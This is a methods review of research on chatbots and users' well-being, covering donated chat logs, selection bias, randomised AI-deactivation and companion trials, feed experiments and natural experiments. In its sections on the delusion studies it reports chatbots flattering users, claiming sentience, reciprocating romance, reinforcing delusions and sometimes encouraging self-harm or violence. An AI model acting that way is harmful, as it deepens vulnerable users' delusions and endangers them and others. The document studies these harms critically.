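A browser extension can collect records directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They built a Chrome extension that saved a participant's chats as a file and let the participant remove sensitive passages before uploading it. They acknowledge that this method probably favoured people who are good with computers.

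The simplest method is to ask users for transcripts in a survey, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Transcripts collected this way can be hard to use. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, but kept only 145 after removing short ones and role-play that seemed unconnected to the user's real identity. That filter is reasonable, but it could remove the start of a delusion. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

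### Consent and identifying details

Someone who agrees to "share your data" may hand over years of messages about their health, their job and their friends. Zhao and colleagues recommend letting participants choose which services, kinds of data and dates to include. The consent screen in *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) let some chatbot users also choose what researchers could use their questions for, where they could store them and how long they could keep them. Karnam and colleagues required participants to donate their conversations but made other files optional. They did not collect the file containing names and phone numbers, and they promised to delete everything within three years of the project's end.

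Leaving out the profile file does not make the records anonymous, because people identify themselves and others in conversation. A donor may have described a friend's breakdown to ChatGPT, and the friend has not consented to sharing that with researchers. Some tools therefore process records on the donor's own device. Zhao and colleagues describe Dona, a tool for messaging apps, which sends researchers the time and length of each message but not its text. Researchers can use this data to study who writes more and how often, but not to tell whether messages are supportive or hostile.

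Researchers need the text of the conversation to know what a chatbot told a suicidal user. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs before analysing them and will not release the logs in full, and Zhang and colleagues published only paraphrased excerpts. These precautions protect donors but prevent other researchers from checking how the teams classified the messages.

### Adding a measure of health

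It is hard to judge people's health from their transcripts alone, so researchers often link transcripts to a questionnaire. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms over the past two weeks. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 5.7% of their conversations about mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else, and 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%. In conversations about health, ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups (16.9% and 16.0%).

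The questionnaire avoids circularity by measuring depression separately from the chats that are supposed to explain it. But each person completed it only once, at the end of a chat history that might go back years. Depression may have led to the late-night conversations, the conversations may have deepened the depression, or insomnia may have contributed to both. Sehgal and colleagues say they cannot infer whether ChatGPT affected symptoms.

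Repeated questionnaires would show when symptoms changed. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 102 people the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, before a week of talking to role-play characters, at the end of that week, and after another week without them. They could not instrument Character.AI itself and used an imitation they had built on GPT-4.1, so the study is not evidence about the deployed product. Some of the more vulnerable participants became more depressed after they stopped. Because every participant had used the chatbot, the study cannot show whether their symptoms would have worsened anyway.

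### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues looked for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and journalists referred others. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group that also gathered the survey reports behind *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). The final sample contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 participants showed them.

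The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for classifying the messages, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" and "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Gemini 3 Flash then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, and a score of 9 for those about harm.

The team checked Gemini against human judgements on 560 messages. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the humans. Two researchers also read every message Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent. Their review removed false alarms but could not recover messages Gemini had missed.

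The chatbots often flattered these users. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in its main chart, but more than 80% in its introduction. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The overall sycophancy figure is harder to interpret because it also counts messages that summarise what the user said to show understanding, which a good counsellor might also do.

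After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and express romantic interest. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write that such themes "promoted" long conversations, a causal claim that their data cannot establish.

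When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this looks like a mix-up with the discouragement rate, because Moore and colleagues' online summary also gives 33.3%. The 82 violent messages came from at most 19 people, so one or two users could account for much of this rate.

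Moore and colleagues say that their sample is not representative and that such experiences may be rare. They had no diagnoses and little information about the participants' later health. They also warn against using the codes to identify delusional conversations, because many of the same behaviours occur in ordinary ones.

The study has no comparison group, so its most striking percentages have no baseline. If ChatGPT flatters ordinary heavy users in 65% of its messages, the 70% rate in this study would do little to explain why these 19 people became deluded, whereas an ordinary rate of 20% would make flattery a much more likely cause. Because the coding tool is public, researchers could run it on conversations donated by people who did not report harm.

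### Larger samples of ordinary users

Karnam et al. and Zhang et al. both recruited donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Neither team required donors to have been harmed.

| | Moore and colleagues | Karnam and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 19 | 300 | 237 |
| Service | Mostly ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
| Condition for entry | Reported harm, and a log showing delusions | At least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity | More than a month of use, with at least three characters |
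| Records | 391,562 messages | 825,672 exchanges | 464,687 messages |
| Payment for chats | None mentioned | $5 | $20 |

Karnam and colleagues examined who steers conversations with ChatGPT. In 18.3% of exchanges, the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT about what to do or discuss next, and in another 24.6% the user did not take up its suggestion, so users followed about 43% of its suggestions. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the three years of records, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o.

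This is useful evidence that not everything in a transcript reflects user demand, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect, because some users would have asked the same follow-up question unprompted. Longer conversations could also explain part of the rise, since they give users more chances to follow at least one suggestion.

The entry conditions also limit the findings. Someone who had a crisis in their first two months with ChatGPT and then stopped using it could not have taken part. The conditions are unusually demanding. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a third-party chatbot service, would have qualified. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of those 837 and found that even then the donors' conversations were more than twice as long, averaging 6.0 exchanges compared with 2.6. The researchers suggest that WildChat's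 users behave differently because they know that others will read their chats, but people may also use a free public service for different purposes.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, of whom 237 donated chats. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. People who used Character.AI more for companionship reported lower well-being, whether the researchers measured companionship by the survey answer, by people's descriptions of their chatbots or by the donated chats. The researchers note that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

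### How donation distorts a percentage

Donors choose whether to take part and often which conversations to share. If that choice depends on what the conversations contain, percentages calculated from the donated conversations will be wrong. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 conversations contain some harmful pattern, and that people donate 10% of those but only 1% of the rest. Researchers would then receive 145 conversations, and 50 of them, or about 34%, would contain the pattern.

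| | All conversations | Donation rate | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the harmful pattern | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Without it | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 145 |

The pattern appears in 50 of 145 donations, or about 34%. In general, if a fraction p of all conversations contain the pattern, and people are r times as likely to donate those as the others,

share among donations = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p).

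A larger study would not fix this error, because the formula does not depend on the number of donors. Donations can also understate how common a pattern is. If embarrassment made people five times less likely to donate the harmful conversations, the pattern would appear in only about 1% of donations. Anyone who knew r could calculate the true 5% from that figure, but estimating r requires information about conversations that nobody donated.

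People drop out at several stages. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to finish.

Checking for selection at only one stage can be misleading. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a follow-up with 767 people, of whom 425 donated a second kind of record and 342 did not. The two groups had used ChatGPT almost equally, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories, so the comparison does not cover people who refused the first time.

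### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues had also surveyed non-donors, so they could check which users were more likely to donate. Their table and its caption show that donors used Character.AI less intensively, though they write the opposite in the text. In a regression that held other traits constant, the coefficient for intensity was −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to −0.38, so each extra point on the intensity scale was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating. People who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to donate, as were people with lower well-being.

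To correct for this, the researchers used a selection model named after the economist James Heckman. It has two equations. The first describes who donates:

a person donates if Zγ + u > 0.

Z stands for known traits such as age, γ for the weight of each trait, and u for everything else that makes the person more or less willing. The second equation describes the outcome, here well-being:

Y = Xβ + e.

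X includes the share of a person's chats that involve companionship, which researchers can see only for donors. The term e is the part of well-being that X does not explain. If unhappy people are more willing to share their chats for reasons missing from Z, u and e are correlated. Donors will then tend to have a lower e than non-donors, and the estimate of β may be wrong.

The Heckman model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Under that assumption, the average e among donors with given traits is

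ρσ × φ(Zγ) ÷ Φ(Zγ),

where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the spread of e, and φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve and the area to its left. The ratio φ ÷ Φ is 0.80 for a donor whose traits implied a 50% chance of donating, and 2.06 for one whose traits implied a 5% chance. Someone who donated against the odds probably had a strong unmeasured reason. Researchers add this ratio to the outcome equation as an extra variable, which removes the bias if the assumptions hold.

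In practice, researchers also need a variable that affects whether people donate but doesn't directly affect their well-being. Without one, the ratio is nearly a linear combination of variables already in the outcome equation. The correction then depends almost entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve, which researchers have little way to check.

Zhang and colleagues' correction is weak because the four variables they used to predict donation (gender, age, relationship status and length of use) also appear in their equation for well-being. They left intensity out of the donation equation, although it was the strongest predictor in their table. The model also accounts only for who donated, not for which conversations they chose to share. The correction may still have helped, but it does not justify treating the 237 donors as representative of all 1,131 people.

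A small change to the design would have made the correction much stronger. The researchers offered a $20 bonus for donating chats. If they had offered $10 to a random half of participants and $30 to the other half, the amount would probably have affected who donated but could hardly have affected the well-being participants had already reported.

### Who leads whom?

A transcript also records the order of messages, which researchers can use to study whether the user or the chatbot drives a delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines this using logs that appear to come from the same 19 people. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

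Their model predicts the label of the next message from the earlier ones. For a user's message, it is

log-odds of a delusion = a + b₁ × (chatbot's earlier delusions) + b₂ × (user's earlier delusions).

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. Recent delusions count for more than old ones, because the weight of each is multiplied by e^(−λ) with every turn. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each of the four paths of influence has its own strength b and rate of decay λ, and half the influence fades after ln 2 ÷ λ turns.

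| Path | Strength (95% interval) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 (4.35 to 7.01) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 (0.88 to 1.61) | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.44) | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.25) | 2.40 | 0.39 |

Under the model, a typical user has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message if neither side has recently endorsed one. Adding 1.25 to the log-odds raises that to about 15%. Users had a far stronger immediate influence on chatbots than chatbots had on users, but the users' influence faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbots' influence was larger. The largest average contribution came from the chatbot's own earlier messages; a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

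Mehta and colleagues then removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model, which predicted users' messages much less well (the likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, where about 8 would be significant at the 5% level). So a chatbot's earlier messages help predict what a user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it is a claim about prediction rather than cause.

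### Why the order of messages is not enough

Some unseen change in the user could produce the same pattern. Suppose a man sends 20% of his messages during manic episodes. He endorses delusions in 40% of those messages and 2% of the others, whatever the chatbot writes. The chatbot responds to his excited tone and endorses a delusion in 60% of its replies during an episode and 5% at other times.

To account for the man's own history, a researcher might look only at moments when his last message contained no delusion. His next message then contains one about 27% of the time if the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion, and about 4% of the time if it does not. The chatbot appears to be leading him, but it has no effect on him. Its reply is only a sign that a manic episode is under way. Including more of his earlier messages would narrow the gap, but would close it only if the labels on those messages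 fully revealed when he was manic.

The real labels are not nearly that good. Most human raters agreed with the language model on only 67% of the user messages it labelled delusional, and it missed 20% of the messages that most raters considered delusional. A yes-or-no label also omits the man's tone, his typing at 4 a.m. and his remark that he no longer needs sleep. The chatbot responds to the full text, so its reply can contain information about his condition that the labels don't. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unseen causes could affect their results and that their model treats the labels as free of error. But they write in their abstract that chatbots "exert longer-lasting influence on humans", a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

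Recruiting people through a support group may also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. The logs come from people who became delusional. Someone whose chatbot called them a prophet, but who didn't believe it, would have had no reason to join the group.

Researchers could test half of the model by experiment. They could branch donated conversations, as Weilnhammer and colleagues branched simulated ones, by replacing a delusional message from the user or the chatbot with a sober one and having the chatbot reply again. This would measure the two paths that lead to the chatbot without putting anyone at risk, if the company still offered the same version. Researchers cannot replay the two paths that lead to the user, and Mehta and colleagues rule out trying to provoke delusions in people as unethical.

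## Randomised experiments run without the company

Random assignment lets researchers rule out causes that nobody recorded, such as the start of a manic episode, which they cannot do from a transcript. It works because people are assigned to groups by chance, regardless of their mood, history or reasons for opening a chatbot.

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, a harmless chatbot looked dangerous because it attracted vulnerable users. If a researcher had tossed a coin to decide who used it, each group would have contained about 500 of the 1,000 vulnerable people, and seldom fewer than 470 or more than 530. Both groups would then have had a crisis rate of about 1.9%. The false effect would have disappeared without anyone having to measure vulnerability. In the notation of potential outcomes,

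E[Y | assigned to use] − E[Y | assigned not to use] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Researchers can observe the left-hand side and want to know the right-hand side, which is the average effect. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the two sides are equal if participants follow their assignments and stay until the end.

Outside researchers can randomise people who agree to take part in a study, although they cannot randomise users inside ChatGPT or X. They can pay users to stop using a product, assign people to start using it, or install software on participants' computers that changes what the product shows them.

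### Paying people to stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. They gave the control group a short break rather than none to make the two groups' expectations more alike and to discourage people from dropping out.

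A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device. It could not detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Participants who complied earned $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

Few participants were looking for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations.

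| Outcome | 14-day group compared with one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness, two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

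A fall of 0.10 standard deviations is small and would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or wider well-being, but they chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed changes as small as the one in loneliness. Their abstract also states that people spent significantly more time socialising, but the average difference between the groups could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that this gap widened over the two weeks.

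The researchers suggest that assistants displace human contact even when people use them for chores, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe no longer asks a relative. Some participants described this, but only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help that would otherwise have come from AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but it did not fall more among those who used ChatGPT for more time each day. That does not fit the displacement theory well, since the heaviest users had the most time to regain.

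A further analysis found that people who were socialising more or having more satisfying contact after one week tended to be less lonely at the end of the study. Zhao and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory, because they randomised the break from AI, not the socialising. People who were already becoming less lonely may have socialised more as a result.

### Dropout and expectations

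Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but they can diverge if different kinds of people drop out of each. In this experiment, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the intervention. By the follow-up two weeks later, the losses had grown to 24% and 34%, leaving 442 people.

Suppose that giving up AI had no effect, and that the control group's extra dropouts were people whose loneliness was improving. The control group would then look lonelier than it really was, because only those who finished were counted. To produce a false gap of 0.10 standard deviations, the extra dropouts would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who stayed. That difference is large, so dropout probably does not explain the whole result, though it could explain part of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates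 after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% avoided AI throughout. The researchers compared everyone by assigned group, whether or not they complied. This keeps the groups comparable but usually understates the effect of stopping. They can correct for non-compliance under further assumptions.

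A harder problem is that participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has gone two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to feel more connected to other people and answer accordingly. At follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference between the groups. The records are noisy and cover fewer people, so they don't prove that anyone misreported. But the mismatch is a reason for caution about the answers on loneliness, which can't be checked against any equivalent record.

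### Assigning people to start

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants proved this with time-stamped screenshots. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on their relationships.

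With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. It would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found. The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, though not after three. This might mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek others out, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

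People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a clue to how chatbots affect social life, but they did not randomise how humanlike people found the chatbot. People enthusiastic about AI might well give high ratings on both questions.

Other trials have produced different results, partly because they used different baselines. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews several. In a six-week trial, college students who used a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who received nothing. In another, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The four-week OpenAI–MIT trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*) had no group without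 a chatbot.

In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial with another baseline. Some participants have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, and the rest carry on as usual. Many people now use AI anyway, so this baseline is not the same as going without AI.

### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

The two kinds of trial estimate different quantities:

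effect of starting = average of Y(start) − Y(never use), among people who are not yet users;

effect of continuing = average of Y(continue) − Y(stop), among people who already are.

A product's effects in a trial can differ from its effects in ordinary use because trial participants differ from the people who choose the product. Among people who answered a survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using Replika, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano report no evidence that companions are more addictive than word games. That finding holds for people assigned to use Replika, but people who seek out a companion may be much more likely to form a habit.

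The effects can also differ because some changes outlast the use that caused them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without X's help. They randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

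Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) among people who had been using the chronological feed. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had been using the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after they switch it off. Among the chronological users whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not.

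The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. The algorithmic feed was X's default, and the 24% who had not been using it may have responded to it differently from other users. Either way, a researcher who had only paid people to switch the algorithm off would have found no effect and might have concluded that it was harmless.

The same problem could affect studies of chatbots. If someone has spent two years asking ChatGPT instead of colleagues, and the colleagues have stopped offering help, a two-week break will not restore those relationships. A break can also disrupt the work of people who have built their day around an assistant. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated what established users gain or lose over two weeks without AI, which is not the total effect of having adopted it.

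### Changing one part of a feed

Participants in the deactivation experiment lost access to every major assistant at once, so the experiment measured the effect of AI use as a whole, compared with whatever people did instead. It does not show whether ChatGPT is worse than Claude, or whether flattery, memory or the choice of model is responsible for the effect. Blocking ChatGPT alone would not answer these questions either, because many people would switch to a rival. To test one design feature, researchers have to change that feature and keep the rest of the product the same.

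Browser extensions let researchers run randomised experiments on feeds without the company's involvement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used one to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the method.

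1. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile.
3. In one experiment, with 727 people, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that it had collected from other participants' feeds.
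4. The control groups used the same extension, with the same delay of about three seconds, but saw X's own order.
5. After three days without changes and seven days with them, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100.

Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and raised warmth by 2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but each result is more credible because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Short surveys inside the feed also showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, by four or five points out of 100, though the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

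This design also greatly reduces the problem of participants' expectations. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants what the extension had done to their experience of X, 74% had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the approach to Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative ways of ranking posts against the platforms' own, with 9,386 people over six months. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because two of the alternatives added posts from accounts they did not follow.

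However, neither team's extension could alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing a whole feed could have a larger effect. The teams also could not observe what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone and people wrote different posts in response. An extension could probably alter ChatGPT's website too, for example by hiding the suggestions at the end of its replies, but it could not change the model or the phone app.

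### Who agrees to take part

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have nobody else to talk to would probably want more money. Random assignment makes the two groups in the experiment comparable with each other, but both may still differ from the people who refused.

Suppose 37% of users would accept the $40, and two weeks without AI lowers their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. The average effect across all users is about −0.04 if the break does nothing for the others, and about −0.23 if it lowers the others' loneliness by 0.30. The experiment is consistent with both. Researchers could learn more by offering randomly chosen people different amounts, such as $40, $100 or $250 a week, and checking whether the effect changes as higher offers bring in users who are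 more reluctant.

### Rare harms and people in crisis

Loneliness is convenient to study because everyone has a score. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are rare, and a trial needs far more people to detect a change in them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₀, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

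If one person in 2,000 has a crisis in a given fortnight without AI, and using AI doubles that risk, an experiment needs about 47,000 people in each group. Paying everyone in one group $80 to stop using AI would cost nearly $3.8 million. An experiment with 625 people would more likely than not include no crisis, even though the risk had doubled. A harm ten times as rare would require about ten times as many people.

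They could run a smaller trial by recruiting people at high risk, but they could not ethically assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that they suspect of encouraging suicide. Taking a chatbot away may not be safe either, since some vulnerable participants in Deng and colleagues' study became more depressed after they stopped using one. Even *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study without random assignment in which 11 people in South Korea gave up language models for four days, warned participants about stress and let them quit at any time.

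Precautions can also remove the behaviour researchers most need to observe. Guingrich and Graziano asked the Replika group not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive or identifying. This protected participants' privacy but discouraged the kind of conversation in which a companion chatbot might do the most good or harm.

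## Natural experiments from bans, outages and model changes

When a government bans a chatbot, a server fails, or a company replaces one model with another, access changes for many people at once, including people in crisis whom researchers could not ethically assign to a treatment or control group. If the timing does not depend on users' choices, researchers can treat the event as a natural experiment.

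Nobody assigns access at random in a natural experiment, so the people who lose access may differ from those who keep it. Following only the people who lost access avoids that problem, but then anything else that changed in the same week can be mistaken for an effect of the event. Researchers usually use difference-in-differences to deal with both problems.

### Difference-in-differences

The method subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period:

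effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

Suppose a regulator blocks a chatbot in one country on 1 June and a neighbouring country does not block it. Researchers ask the chatbot's users in both countries whether they are sleeping badly.

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 30% | 26% | −4 points |
| Neighbouring country | 24% | 23% | −1 point |

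The estimated effect of the ban is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. People in the first country slept worse to begin with, but the subtraction removes any difference that stays constant. The method can therefore remove confounding from lasting causes, such as a history of depression, even if nobody has measured them.

It depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. If Y(0) now stands for the outcome without the ban, the assumption is

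E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | affected] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | unaffected].

Researchers cannot check this directly, because they never see what June would have been like in the first country without the ban. They usually check whether outcomes in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier months. That helps, but it cannot rule out a new cause that begins at the same time as the ban. For example, if students in the first country finished their exams on 31 May, they might have slept better in June even without the ban.

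The parallel-trends assumption is especially awkward for rare harms. Suppose 4% of heavy users and 1% of other people have a crisis in a normal month, and a stressful month raises both rates by half, to 6% and 1.5%. The rate rises by 2 percentage points among heavy users and 0.5 among other people, so a difference-in-differences analysis would give an estimated effect of 1.5 points when the true effect was zero. Comparing ratios would give the right answer here, but researchers seldom know in advance which scale is correct.

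### The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model three days after release. Customers got it back on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether the model made programmers more productive.

Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a leading coding benchmark. The outcome was the merge rate on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to a project's code in "pull requests" and someone accepts them by merging them. The merge rate is the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Some pull requests name the Claude model that helped write them.

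The statistical model is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Y is 1 if the pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days and 0 if not. The term α is each developer's usual merge rate, γ captures whatever affected everyone on that day, and ε is the remaining error. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, from the three days of access, and from the two weeks after access returned. The model measures each of these periods against the suspension, so the effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

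That average was 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The merge rate was slightly higher with access, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As a check, β₀ should be near zero, because nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger in magnitude than the main result, so ordinary drift between the groups could hide or imitate an effect of 1.4 points.

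The design still has a clear advantage over comparing the models people happen to use. In a separate sample from July and August, pull requests naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 points more often than those naming Fable 5, which would make the weaker model look better. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

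### Correcting for take-up

Developers who had access to Fable 5 did not use it for everything. Of their pull requests that credited Claude, 82.3% named Fable 5 during the first three days and 26.9% after access returned, compared with 0.9% during the suspension. The average difference is

(82.3 + 26.9) ÷ 2 − 0.9 ≈ 54 percentage points.

To estimate the effect per pull request that actually used Fable 5, Hua divided the effect of access by this difference in use:

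1.4 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 2.6 points.

Hua reports 2.7 (−2.6 to +8.0); the difference is presumably due to rounding. Researchers can apply the same correction to a randomised experiment in which some participants ignore their assignment.

The correction does not make up for scarce data. Developers used Fable 5 for few pull requests after access returned, so the corrected estimate from that period alone is imprecise, at +8.5 points with an interval from −6.3 to +23.4.

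It also assumes that access affects the outcome only through use. This is fairly reasonable for code, although a developer who loses a favourite tool might also work worse with the others. It would be a poor assumption for a companion app, because someone who grieves for a lost companion is reacting to the loss itself as well as to going without the conversations. Dividing their distress by the drop in use would therefore not give the effect of a conversation.

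### Why the result settles less than its title suggests

Fable 5 users had about 92% of their pull requests merged during the suspension, so the model could have raised that rate by only about 8 points. The corrected interval reaches +8.0, which means the data are compatible with Fable 5 doing slight harm, having no effect, or preventing nearly every failure that would otherwise have occurred. Hua also found no change in merges within an hour, which had more room to rise, but that interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

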